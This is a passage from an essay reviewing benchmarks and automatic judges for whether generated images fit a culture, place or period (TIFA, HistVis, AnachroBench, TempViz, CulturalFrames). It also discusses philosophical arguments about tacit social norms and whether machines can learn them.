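The procedure starts with a language model, GPT-3, which was given 15 worked examples to imitate. It picks out the elements of the prompt, which may be things, actions, colours, numbers or positions, and writes two questions about each. If the picture is faithful to the prompt, the answer to the first question is "yes" and the answer to the second is the element itself. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 wrote "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?", along with similar pairs for the dog, the beach, the ocean, the standing and the position.

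Some of these questions are bad. "What type of place is this?" came up twice for the dog, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". A separate question-answering program therefore tries to answer every question from the text of the prompt alone. If its answers do not agree with GPT-3's, the question is dropped. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only seven unreasonable.

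A vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the picture alone. The score is the number of answers that match the prompt, divided by the number of questions. If a picture gets five out of six, its score is about 0.83, and the question it missed shows what is wrong.

TIFA is well suited to finding a missing landmark if the prompt names it. For a prompt that requests the Lotus Tower in Colombo, it generates a question about whether the tower is in the image. The accuracy of the answer depends on how well the model answering the question knows the tower. A model that has rarely seen it might accept any tall tower with a bulge at the top. TIFA does not detect that something is missing if the prompt doesn't mention it. For example, "New Zealand in the 1700s" contains no word from which GPT-3 could derive a question about fortified Māori settlements.

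### A picture that passes every question

The same gap lets socially incoherent images pass. Suppose somebody types "A family at a gurdwara", and the generator returns a sharp, well-lit picture of a family boating on the gurdwara's pool. TIFA might produce the following questions.

| Element | Question | Answer from the prompt | Answer from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Is there a family? | Yes | Yes |
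| Family | Who is in the picture: a family, a sports team or a school class? | A family | A family |
| Gurdwara | Is this a gurdwara? | Yes | Yes |
| Gurdwara | What kind of building is this: a gurdwara, a mosque or a church? | A gurdwara | A gurdwara |
| At | Is the family at the gurdwara? | Yes | Yes |
| At | Is the family at the gurdwara or far away from it? | At the gurdwara | At the gurdwara |

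All six answers match, so the picture gets a perfect score of 1. The table leaves out the question that would have exposed the error, which is whether people go boating at a gurdwara. The prompt doesn't mention a boat, so nothing in it would lead the language model to write that question. Even if the model had written it, the filter should remove it, because nobody can work out the answer from the words "A family at a gurdwara".

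The vision-language model that answered the six questions may have recognised the boat, and may even have enough knowledge of Sikh practice to flag it as an error. This kind of failure therefore shows a limit of the procedure and is poor evidence about the model's knowledge.

With a slightly different prompt, such as "A family praying at a gurdwara", TIFA would have produced a question about what the family is doing, and the picture would have failed it. Users can also add their own questions. Someone who knows gurdwaras could add "Is anyone boating?" and the method would catch the error, but only if that person had thought of boats before seeing the picture.

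Kasaei and Rohban (2025) make a more general version of this complaint in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, arguing that existing evaluations test what the prompt requested and overlook what the generator added. They sort the additions into objects, attributes and relations. For example, a generator may add a rider to a requested horse, always show "a doctor" as a man in a white coat, or include a leash when asked for "a man and a dog". They want evaluations to cover these additions too, but do not propose a procedure.

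Such a procedure would have to separate bad additions from good ones. A program that listed everything in the gurdwara picture that the prompt did not mention, such as the clothes, the sky, the water and the boat, would list nearly the whole picture, and almost all of it would be harmless. Identifying the boat as the error takes the same knowledge that was missing from the six questions.

### Guessing the anachronisms in advance

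Anachronisms are easier to anticipate. Any person or language model asked what might be wrong in a picture of the eighteenth century can think of telephones and cars. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) builds a method on this. Its dataset, HistVis, contains 30,000 pictures that three text-to-image models made from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". The prompts combine 100 everyday activities with ten periods, and each model produced ten pictures for every combination.

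For each prompt, a language model proposes things that would be out of place in that period and writes a yes-or-no question about each. For the music prompt it might suggest audio devices and ask whether the person is using headphones or a smartphone. Three vision-language models then look at the picture and answer, and the majority decides. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić summarise the results for each kind of anachronism with two numbers:

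Frequency = pictures in which the anachronism was found / all pictures by that model for that period

Severity = pictures in which the anachronism was found / times the language model proposed it

If phone equipment appears in 10 of 1,000 eighteenth-century pictures, its frequency is 1%. If the language model proposed it ten times and it appeared every time, its severity is 1. The published definition of severity, however, divides a count of pictures by a count of prompts. Each prompt produced ten pictures per model, so severity stays between 0 and 1 only if every picture counts as a separate proposal.

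Stable Diffusion 3 was the worst of the three generators. The method flagged anachronisms in 20% of its nineteenth-century pictures and 25% of those set in the 1930s. Anachronisms across the study included a vacuum cleaner in the nineteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. Audio devices and ironing equipment had high severity, which suggests that the activity in the prompt influenced the picture more than the date did. Clothing was the most frequent anachronism but had low severity, so the generators did not get it wrong consistently. The method's verdicts matched those of most human viewers for 75% of the pictures in a sample, although the viewers were members of the public, not historians.

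HistVis goes beyond TIFA because its questions do not have to follow from the prompt. The same approach might work for places as well as periods. A language model asked what would be out of place at a gurdwara would probably list shoes and uncovered heads, because advice for visitors mentions them. It might omit boats, because such advice has little reason to mention them. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić acknowledge that even their lists of anachronisms cover mainly the prominent, recurring ones.

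### Seeing a modern object and noticing that it is wrong

A simpler approach is to ask a model judge whether a picture fits a given place and period. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well vision-language models do this. It uses real photographs rather than generated scenes, so the researchers knew which pictures were wrong and why.

The dataset began with 8,456 photographs taken in eight countries between 1870 and 1929. Google's Gemini models filtered these and inserted a modern object, such as a golf cart or a helicopter, into each remaining one. There were 45 kinds of object, all invented or first widely adopted after 1930. Two people checked every edited photograph for plausible size, placement and style, which left 1,600 pairs of original and edited photographs.

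Park and colleagues asked the 18 models in the test whether each photograph contained the object and whether the scene was consistent with a stated country and period, such as France in 1870–1919. They could then count how often a model that correctly detected the object in an edited photograph also labelled the scene inconsistent.

Many models could see an inserted object but often failed to recognize that it did not belong to the period. Llama 3.2, a freely available model from Meta, was better than nearly all the others at seeing the objects, yet it rejected only 23% of the edited photographs in which it had seen one. GPT-4o rejected 74%, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 rejected 91% and 92%. The two Gemini models also accepted more than 93% of the scenes in which they had seen an inserted object that did belong to the period, so they were not simply rejecting every edited photograph.

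Three people who took the same test on a smaller sample rejected 89%, slightly less than Gemini. This comparison favors the models because it leaves out every photograph in which they missed the object, and the people missed almost no objects. Park and colleagues also counted how often a judge gave the right verdict on both the original and the edited photograph. By that measure, people beat every model in seven of the eight countries, though by only two to four percentage points in the United States and Russia. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. For conspicuous objects with a known date, the evidence gives little support to the idea that a machine trained on patterns cannot judge whether a scene fits its time.

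The researchers looked more closely at 84 difficult pairs, chosen because most of six selected models saw the object and still accepted the scene. When asked to justify their verdicts, the models mentioned the object in 165 of 175 correct answers but in only 28 of 329 wrong ones. The researchers then added a note that named the object and gave the period of its invention or wide adoption. GPT-4o's accuracy on these pairs rose from 11% to 93%, while Llama 3.2 did not improve. The note might have supplied a date that GPT-4o did not know, or it might only have drawn attention to the object. The experiment doesn't show which, but in either case GPT-4o could apply the rule once the note had pointed out the relevant fact.

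### Subtler signs of time

*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, January 2026) studies signs of time that are less obvious than a helicopter over a street in 1900. Its 7,940 prompts cover landscapes, animals, buildings, maps and works of art. They include a one-month-old alpaca, the Berlin Wall on a day in 1983 and a map of Europe in 1938. For buildings that no longer exist, the prompts give dates before and after the demolition.

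Two trained annotators judged 500 pictures from five text-to-image models. No model got the time right in more than 75% of its pictures in any category, and maps were the hardest category. FLUX made pictures without visible flaws in 87% of cases, but only 38% of its pictures showed the right time. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, made less coherent pictures but got the time right in 46%, the highest average of the five.

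Automatic judges had trouble with the same pictures. CLIPScore had no significant relation to the annotators' verdicts, and a version of TIFA's questions did little better than chance in most categories. GPT-5 did best, with a macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect pictures, of 72%, compared with 48% for random guessing. It made the most mistakes on the ages of animals and the fewest on maps. A model can compare the borders on a historical map with facts it has learned, but people seldom describe how an old alpaca looks different from a middle-aged one.

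Holtermann and colleagues left people out of their prompts. They reasoned that including people would mean varying their backgrounds as well as the dates, which would turn a study of time into one of stereotypes. This made sense for their purpose, but it excluded the manners and dress that participants in the South Asian workshops had called outdated.

### A smartphone and a covered head

One of those participants, an Indian woman in the workshops that Qadri and colleagues ran, gave an example of such a custom. She said her mother and grandmother covered their heads, but women in villages no longer do. She would call a generated image of a present-day village out of date if every woman in it had her head covered.

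A smartphone in 1890 is a much simpler error. Nobody anywhere had one, so the date of its invention is enough to identify the mistake, whatever the country, age group or occasion. Park and colleagues chose their 45 objects with this in mind and excluded any with an ambiguous history. They did not check when each country adopted each object, and they note that the test therefore omits subtler cases. A wall telephone in 1890 would be such a case, because it could be right in a city office and wrong in a remote village. A historian could still check it against records of where the telephone lines ran.

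The covered head has no date of invention, and the cloth is as available now as it was two generations ago. If the participant is right about villages in general, the change is in who wears it and what others expect of them. Old and new customs may overlap for years, so a picture of a grandmother with her head covered beside a bareheaded granddaughter would be correct. A HistVis-style question such as "Are the women covering their heads?" has no single right answer for such a family. A checker would need to know how old each woman is meant to be, where she lives and what she is doing. At a gurdwara, for instance, everyone is expected to cover their head, so the cloth would be right on women of all ages.

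## Why are the norms behind a believable scene hard to state?

One way to give a checker the knowledge it lacks about covered heads is to ask people in the region and record their answers in a table. Suppose the region has 20 common garments. Whether one looks right on a person might depend on the place (10 options), the occasion (5), her generation (3), and whether she is in a town or a village (2). The table then needs 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 6,000 entries.

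People make distinctions this fine. In the South Asian workshops that Qadri and colleagues ran, one Indian participant said they would wear a certain outfit in the village but not in the city. A Pakistani participant expected women in a bazaar to wear traditional clothes, not a crop top, "even though that is very me".

At ten seconds each, one person could fill in the 6,000 entries in under 17 hours, but a realistic table would be much larger because people wear several garments at once. Twenty garments make 190 possible pairs, which would need 57,000 entries, and 1,140 possible sets of three, which would need 342,000. Including jewellery, posture and company would multiply the number again, and some entries would go out of date every year.

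So far the difficulty is only the amount of work involved. Several philosophers and sociologists have argued that more work would not solve the problem, either because people could not write down everything they know or because even a complete set of rules would not be enough.

### Knowing and telling

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Knowing how to ride a bicycle, for example, did not mean he could tell anyone how he kept his balance. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes a later example of Polanyi's that is closer to judging pictures. We can recognise a familiar face among a million others, yet we usually cannot say how.

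Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we recognise a friend, we attend to the face as a whole and rely on details such as the eyebrows and the set of the mouth without attending to them. These details get their meaning from the face they belong to, and Polanyi wrote that "when we focus our attention wholly on a particular, we destroy its meaning". We can tell people what we attend to, but we may have little or no idea what we merely rely on.

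The picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club in Pakistan fits this account fairly well. The participant who objected to it probably took in the clothes, faces and jewellery together and saw a picnic where she expected a protest, though an earring alone would not have suggested either.

But she did mention the jewellery once she had thought about the picture. Polanyi's account explains why she might not have listed it beforehand, and why other participants could only say that a picture had a "vibe". It does not establish how much they would still be unable to put into words if somebody kept asking.

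### Unspoken, bodily and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides it into three kinds according to why it is hard to make explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins came across it in the 1970s while studying laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. None of the scientists succeeded with written sources alone. The laser had a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, and anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside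 down above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They did not have to know why a short wire mattered, which became common knowledge only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Polanyi himself gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle:

r ∝ v² / α

A rider moving at speed v and tilting at angle α should steer a curve to that side, with a radius r proportional to v² / α. Nobody can calculate this quickly enough to ride by it, but Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might.

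Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, presents Collins's contrast between balancing on a bicycle and riding it in traffic. Balance depends on physics, which is the same in every city, while riding in traffic depends on what local drivers, cyclists and pedestrians expect of one another. On Collins's view, individuals borrow this knowledge from their society and can keep it current only by living there. He thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may one day explain it. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

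The objection to boating at a gurdwara looks relational, as do most of the workshop complaints, because people could put them into plain words.

A better example of collective knowledge may be the Pakistani judges' sense that a shalwar kameez looked like a theatre costume. A tunic can have only so much embroidery before it stops looking like everyday clothing, and that limit probably differs between Lahore and a village, changes with fashion, and is not up to any one person. Judging it resembles the baker's judgement of a loaf. However, Collins warns that the three kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. A viewer who cannot explain what is wrong with a tunic may therefore know something that nobody could state, or may just never have tried to state it.

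### Rules that end in "et cetera"

Even a stated norm may be hard to apply. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied the methods ordinary people use to make sense of everyday life, a field he named ethnomethodology. He argued that rules never cover all the circumstances in which people must use them, so every rule carries an unwritten "et cetera". *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On* (Burns, 2025) traces this idea through Garfinkel's work with his colleague Harvey Sacks, who similarly noted that any description of a thing "could be indefinitely extended".

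Suppose a developer gives a checker the rule "Nobody goes boating at a gurdwara." The checker then rejects a picture of a volunteer in a small boat clearing leaves from the pool, which would probably offend no one. The developer adds an exception for cleaning, but the exception doesn't cover a picture of boats bringing families to shelter in the building during a flood, or one of a child with a toy boat. A Sikh viewer could judge all these cases without preparing for any of them. The woman in the workshop said that boating is "never done" in a religious place, but she was talking about pleasure trips and could trust her listeners to know that.

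Garfinkel also exposed unstated norms by having people break them. Vom Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, says these exercises uncover the "seen but unnoticed" features of familiar scenes. In *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities*, Garfinkel (1967) had students behave like lodgers in their own homes for between 15 minutes and an hour. They were polite and formal and spoke only when spoken to. Most families were bewildered, and some were angry. No household has a rule against good manners, but the students had broken an expectation about how formal a son or daughter should be.

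Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* also mentions an exercise in which students tried to bargain over goods with fixed prices. Some were surprised to get a discount. The norm against bargaining was weaker than they had thought, and they hadn't found out because they had never tested it. People who say that something is "never done" may also be overestimating a norm they have never tested.

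Faulty image generators produce such breaches by accident. Researchers would probably not have thought to ask Sikhs about boats, but a picture of people boating prompted an answer straight away. The method finds only the norms that a generator happens to break. Still, when reporters cover a breach, they put another norm in writing. Those covering the Icelandic police picture, for example, explained that officers there do not carry guns.

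### Going on in the same way

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that even a rule with no exceptions can leave open how to apply it. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pupil does well until he passes 1,000, when he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. He insists that he is going on in the same way, and everything he has been shown fits his version of the rule as well as the teacher's. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may take the explanation in an odd way too. If people always needed an interpretation to apply a rule, they would need another to apply the interpretation, and they could never start. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people do once they have been trained in a custom.

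Visitors to a gurdwara have to cover their heads, and many gurdwaras want a scarf and do not accept a hat. A generated picture of a man there in a baseball cap may therefore be wrong even though his head is covered. Adding "hats do not count" to the rule would leave it unclear whether a raincoat hood is a hat. Regular worshippers know what to do about hoods without a longer rule.

This argument shows that a written list of norms depends on readers who already apply words such as "covered" as local people do. It does not show that social norms in particular are beyond machines, because it applies to every rule, including the rule for adding two, which a pocket calculator can follow.

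The argument is also a problem for replacing rules with examples, because any finite set of examples can be continued in more than one way. People with a similar upbringing mostly continue them alike, but only tests on new cases can show whether a trained program does the same. Burns reports a different complaint from Garfinkel, who said in a taped conversation with Sacks, probably from 1963 or 1964, that Wittgenstein left him to work out how people actually manage to follow a rule.

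### What respectful things have in common

Some norms use words, such as "respectful", that are hard for outsiders to apply. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality "thick" because they describe an action and evaluate it at once. Ryle and Geertz used the word differently, applying it to descriptions.

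The philosopher John McDowell argued in a 1981 essay, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", that the things a community calls by an evaluative word may have nothing in common that an outsider could pick out without some grasp of what the community cares about. An outsider who tried to sort them by neutral features alone could not predict how the community would use the word in a new case.

Respect looks different in different settings. A man covers his head to enter a gurdwara but takes off his hat to enter a church. Worshippers at a mosque remove their shoes, while a soldier at a military funeral wears polished boots. These people share no garment, posture or gesture, so a program can't recognize respect by looking for a single visual signature.

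Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree on how to apply them to new cases. This would be inexplicable if the examples had no pattern in common, so there must be one, though it may be too complicated for anybody to state. A follower of McDowell can answer that the examples do share something, since they are all respectful, but that people see this only once they understand the point of showing respect.

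Williams himself thought that an observer could learn to anticipate how a community uses a thick concept without sharing its values, though the observer would have to imagine the community's outlook from the inside. A program that checks pictures only needs to anticipate that use. It can also draw on more than neutral visual features, because people write a great deal about what they find respectful and why. McDowell's argument is strong against a program that uses only shapes and colours, but much weaker if the program has also been trained on what people say.

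### Tacit does not mean unlearnable

The best objection to these arguments is that a learner does not need anyone to state the norms. Children learn the grammar of their language long before they can explain it. Polanyi's own example, face recognition, no longer works as an argument against machines. People still cannot say how they recognise a face, but neural networks trained on photographs of faces now do it routinely.

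The same reasoning applies to the table of clothes, because a learner needs its regularities, not every entry. If each garment, place, occasion, generation and setting made an outfit more or less likely to fit independently of the others, 20 + 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 40 numbers would be enough to work out all 6,000 entries. But a garment may suit one place and not another, so a learner may also need a number for each pair, such as a garment with a place or an occasion with a generation. There are 531 possible pairs, which brings the total to 571 numbers, less than a tenth of the table. The learner could then fill in entries it had never been given.

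Pattern recognition would go wrong where a norm depends on a combination of three or more things. Jewellery may look normal at the Press Club on most days and at protests elsewhere, but strange on women protesting at the Press Club. How often norms work this way is an empirical question, and the answer determines how many examples a learner needs.

Older programs followed rules that people had dictated, whereas neural networks find patterns for themselves. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins gives the example of a network that can reportedly sort a jumble of badly handwritten numerals into the right ten classes without being told what the classes are. Because those classes come from human culture, the network has learned something cultural that nobody explained to it. Collins concedes that such systems come closer than any earlier kind of AI to socialisation,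 the process by which people absorb the ways of a group.

He also recalls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that chess grandmasters see the board as a whole in a way they cannot fully explain. Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, but computers did so by searching through possible moves. Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters think, but he could infer little from that about what a machine could do by other means.

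Thornton makes a related criticism of Collins, who regards cycling as less tacit because a robot might do it by formula. Thornton replies that this confuses a person's knowledge with the task. A skilled typist knows where the keys are without being able to list them, a beginner has to look, and an automatic typing machine knows nothing, yet all three can type the same page. If Thornton is right, the fact that local people hold a norm tacitly does not settle whether a program can flag pictures that breach it.

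### Learning from a society or from its records

Collins replies that a language model is "born into a body of text" and not into a society. A child first learns from a small family whose members mostly agree about what things are called and how to behave, and who correct mistakes. On the internet, mainstream and eccentric opinions appear side by side, and how often people write something doesn't show how many accept it. Photographs have a similar problem because people take far more of them at weddings and festivals than on ordinary mornings. This may be why the generated shalwar kameez was so ornate.

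In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of the group called it "professionally done", but they decided to ignore it, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author and it seemed to them a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire this kind of judgement largely by talking within closed groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations. Something similar must be true of families, since nobody writes it down when relatives in Lahore agree on the way home that a guest was overdressed.

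How much this proves is doubtful. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach the same verdict on the paper from written sources alone. They can also imagine a model that handles speech being placed among the physicists, where it could pick up their understanding much as Collins did over 45 years, provided its exposure was structured like a human apprentice's. Their argument is therefore an objection to how developers train models now, and it leaves open what a differently trained model could learn. *More problems of large language models* (2026) supports this reading by tracing 13 kinds of failure in these models to one main cause, their sources of information.

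Collins's own career is also evidence against a strict requirement to participate. He never worked as a physicist, but he twice answered questions convincingly in tests of whether he could pass for one. His explanation is that someone who talks with a group for long enough can learn to talk and judge as its members do, even without doing what they do. If talk can replace practice to that extent, records of talk may contain much of the knowledge too. Similarly, a historian who never lived in the society of 1890 can find errors in a picture of it by relying on what that society left behind. Collins could answer that the historian grew up in some society and learned there what it is to have norms at all.

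Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the idea of collective knowledge. He argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with one another, not that the group has further knowledge of its own. If Turner is right, a newcomer to Lahore picks up a set of habits, formed by many individual reactions to what she wears and does. A machine that received enough such reactions might form similar habits, though Turner's argument does not establish that it would. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, acknowledged that the matter is open, calling abilities such as speaking a native language "the most philosophically contentious case".

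### Unstated, unphotographed and changing norms

Whatever the answer to that dispute, a program that learns from records faces three practical obstacles, and they call for different remedies.

Some norms are missing from the records because nobody has bothered to state them. Researchers can fill this gap by asking people, preferably while showing them a picture that breaks the norm, because people answer more easily when they have something to object to.

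Other norms are hard to learn from photographs because people seldom break them. There may be no photograph of a pleasure trip on a gurdwara's pool, so a program may have no example of the mistake it is supposed to catch. With enough photographs, the absence can be a clue. Suppose that boats appear in 1 in 100 photographs of ornamental pools. If gurdwara pools were no different, the chance of finding no boat in 1,000 independent photographs of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so it would be safe to conclude that something keeps boats away. With only 50 photographs, the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the absence would be very weak evidence. Norms at famous temples are therefore much easier to learn than those at a press club, because there are more photographs of the temples.

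Even from a million photographs, the program could not determine whether the boats stay away because people disapprove or because the water is too shallow. Written sources are more useful here, because people can write that an act is wrong even if no one has done it.

Changing norms are a problem even when records are plentiful. If women in a village covered their heads for a century and stopped five years ago, most photographs of the village may still show covered heads. Adding more old photographs to the training set would only strengthen the wrong conclusion that women there still cover their heads. Collins notes that a fixed set of rules soon goes out of date, and that neural networks can keep up with a society only to the extent that changes on the internet reflect changes in that society. Developers could give recent photographs more weight if they knew when and where each one was taken.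 That would help most in cities where people post thousands of pictures a day, and least in a village where a few families post pictures from weddings, at which women may still cover their heads.

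## How closely do automatic scores follow local people's judgements?

Researchers can test a program by asking it and local people to score the same pictures, then comparing the scores. They don't first have to work out how fully a society's photographs and texts record its norms. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for scenes of family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and holidays in ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

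### What local raters found missing

The researchers used GPT-4o to turn passages from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource on customs around the world, into short prompts for everyday scenes. A passage about respect for elders in India, for example, became "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple." For prompts about etiquette, they told GPT-4o not to name the rule, so that an image generator would have to know it already. Three people from the relevant country then checked each prompt, and the researchers kept the 983 that at least two approved.

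Four text-to-image models each made one picture per prompt. FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Imagen 3 date from 2024, and GPT-Image dates from 2025. Safety filters blocked some requests, mostly those sent to Imagen 3, which left 3,637 pictures.

Three local raters scored each picture. All of them had grown up in the country, and all still lived there, except in the Chinese group. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the picture matched the prompt. Raters who gave less than 1 had to explain why and say whether the fault concerned an explicit expectation (stated in the prompt), an implicit one (left unstated), or both.

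The prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" mentions the couple and the vows but not the sacred fire or the priest, which people who know such weddings expect to see. A picture with no fire could match every word of the prompt and still look wrong to them. TIFA would give that picture full marks, because it scores pictures using questions drawn from the prompt.

The raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. In those cases, they found fault with something stated 68% of the time and something unstated 49% of the time, sometimes both. Out of every 100 ratings, the raters faulted only stated things in about 22, only unstated things in about 14, and both in about 8.

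### Why stated requests caused more trouble

These figures cast some doubt on the idea that unstated norms are the main problem, since the generators failed more often at what the prompt asked for. However, the distinction between stated and unstated expectations differs from the one between physical errors and social incoherence.

Local knowledge helped raters notice many of the cases where an image failed to show something the prompt had stated. One prompt asked for a Polish family passing a platter of pierogi, and two raters objected that the dumplings were not pierogi. A Chinese rater rejected the porridge in a picture of the Laba Festival because the real dish has at least eight ingredients. Most outsiders would have accepted both pictures. By contrast, the fire missing from the wedding picture was expected but not stated in the prompt, and anyone can check for it at a glance once somebody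 has thought of it.

The raters often marked words such as "Iranian" or "Brazilian" as badly depicted, in some cases because the picture lacked something specific to the country that the prompt had not specified. The 68% therefore probably includes some failures that depended on unstated knowledge. A missing item is also easier to notice when the prompt names it.

The mix of faults also depends on the generator. GPT-Image had the highest average score, 0.85, and its faults were split about evenly between details stated in the prompt and unstated expectations. FLUX and Stable Diffusion averaged 0.63 and 0.66, and more of their faults concerned stated details. If newer generators follow prompts more closely, unstated expectations may account for a larger share of the remaining faults, even as the total falls.

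The raters' comments also differed by country. In Canada and Germany, about two-thirds were about things stated in the prompt. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were, and most were about missing rituals, unsuitable clothes or the wrong setting. Comments from India, China and South Africa were split about evenly. Nayak and colleagues conclude that generators have more trouble with unstated expectations in Asia and the Middle East.

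That is plausible if the training images show more of Canadian life than of Iranian life, but the raters may also have differed in what they chose to mention. The Japanese raters averaged 44 years old, compared with 31 to 38 elsewhere, and raters over 45 generally gave lower scores than younger ones. Age cannot explain the Iranian result, because the raters there averaged 32.

### Two kinds of model judge

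Nayak and colleagues next compared the raters' scores with those of several automatic metrics. The two that followed the raters most closely, VIEScore and UnifiedReward, both use a vision-language model as a judge. CLIPScore and TIFA followed the raters less closely.

VIEScore gives a general-purpose model the prompt, the picture and directions for scoring, and the model returns a number and a written reason. This study used GPT-4o, from 2024. UnifiedReward is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, trained further on a varied collection of human scores and preferences that did not focus on culture.

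The table gives Spearman correlations with the local raters' scores for how well each picture matched its prompt.

| What was compared with local ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Other local raters | 0.38 |
| VIEScore with its usual instructions | 0.30 |
| VIEScore with the instructions written for the raters | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training as a judge | 0.17 |
| UnifiedReward, the same model after training | 0.31 |

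### Weak metrics or inconsistent raters?

The metric's correlation of 0.31 with local people's judgements is too low for it to be much use in checking a single poster. But local people's agreement with one another was only 0.38, so the metric may look weak mainly because their ratings are inconsistent.

The figure of 0.38 is not a ceiling, however. Suppose that each rating combines a judgement that local people share with random error by the individual rater. Then:

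Correlation between two raters = 0.38

Correlation between one rater and the shared judgement = √0.38 ≈ 0.62

A program that reproduced the shared judgement exactly would have a correlation of 0.62 with a single rater's scores. UnifiedReward's 0.31 would therefore imply a correlation of 0.31 / 0.62 = 0.50 with the shared judgement, compared with 0.62 for a typical rater. This assumes the researchers compared the metrics with individual ratings. If they used the average of three raters, the ceiling would be about 0.80, and UnifiedReward's correlation with the shared judgement would be 0.39.

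These are rough estimates, because the raters could choose from only three scores and some of their disagreements may have been genuine differences of opinion. Others were only about severity. For example, the two people who objected to the pierogi agreed about the mistake, but one gave the picture 0 and the other 0.5. So the raters' inconsistency explains part of the low correlation, but the metrics also seem to do worse than an ordinary local rater.

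Another way to limit the effect of inconsistent ratings is to leave out close comparisons. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, paired pictures from the same dataset that shared a prompt, and dropped the pairs with similar human scores, about 9% of the total. GPT-4o picked the picture people preferred in 72.5% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A small model that the researchers trained on such pairs did so in 83.5%.

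Inconsistent ratings can't explain the gap of 11 percentage points between the two models, because both had to predict the same ratings. The trained model may have had an unfair advantage, though, because the same four generators made the pictures for training and testing. It could have learned to prefer the style of the better generators without learning much about culture.

### Reasons, instructions and training

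VIEScore's written reasons show more directly which faults its scoring missed. For images in which at least two raters had explained a fault, Nayak and colleagues had four language models rate how well VIEScore's reason covered the raters' complaints. The average rating was 2.19 out of 5, where 2 meant the reason covered only a small part of the complaints. The researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand and found them consistent.

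One prompt was for an image of a Japanese family eating osechi-ryori, the traditional New Year food. A rater objected that the food looked more like sushi, that someone was holding chopsticks strangely, and that Japanese people do not usually whiten their faces at New Year. GPT-4o, as VIEScore's judge, wrote that the picture matched the prompt and cited the kimonos and sliding doors as signs of authenticity. It seems to have given credit for recognisable Japanese things regardless of whether they suited a family meal. The same approach would also favour the Irish birthday party with its shamrocks and leprechaun hats.

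Other failures had little to do with norms. For a picture meant to show worshippers lighting candles at a Jain temple in India, GPT-4o praised the way they were lighting them. A rater pointed out that there were no candles. Knowing more about Jain customs would not prevent this mistake, because the model failed to identify what was in the image.

Nayak and colleagues then replaced VIEScore's instructions with the ones they had written for the human raters, telling GPT-4o to consider unstated details such as clothing, food and gestures, and giving it an example from the country concerned. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.32 and the average mark for the reasons from 2.19 to 2.37. The improvement in correlation was statistically significant but small, so the lack of such instructions was not GPT-4o's main problem.

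Training made a bigger difference. UnifiedReward's correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from, although the training examples did not focus on culture. The correlation with ratings of image quality also rose, from 0.01 to 0.17. So part of what the small model lacked was probably a general ability to score pictures as people do. Low correlations on cultural pictures are therefore not a direct measure of missing social knowledge.

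In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, rewrote the 200 prompts with the lowest scores to make unstated expectations explicit, adding details of the setting, people, objects and mood. FLUX then made new pictures, and the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. No local people rated the new pictures, so the evidence of improvement comes only from VIEScore, which had not reflected many of their earlier complaints.

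### Judges that choose a picture

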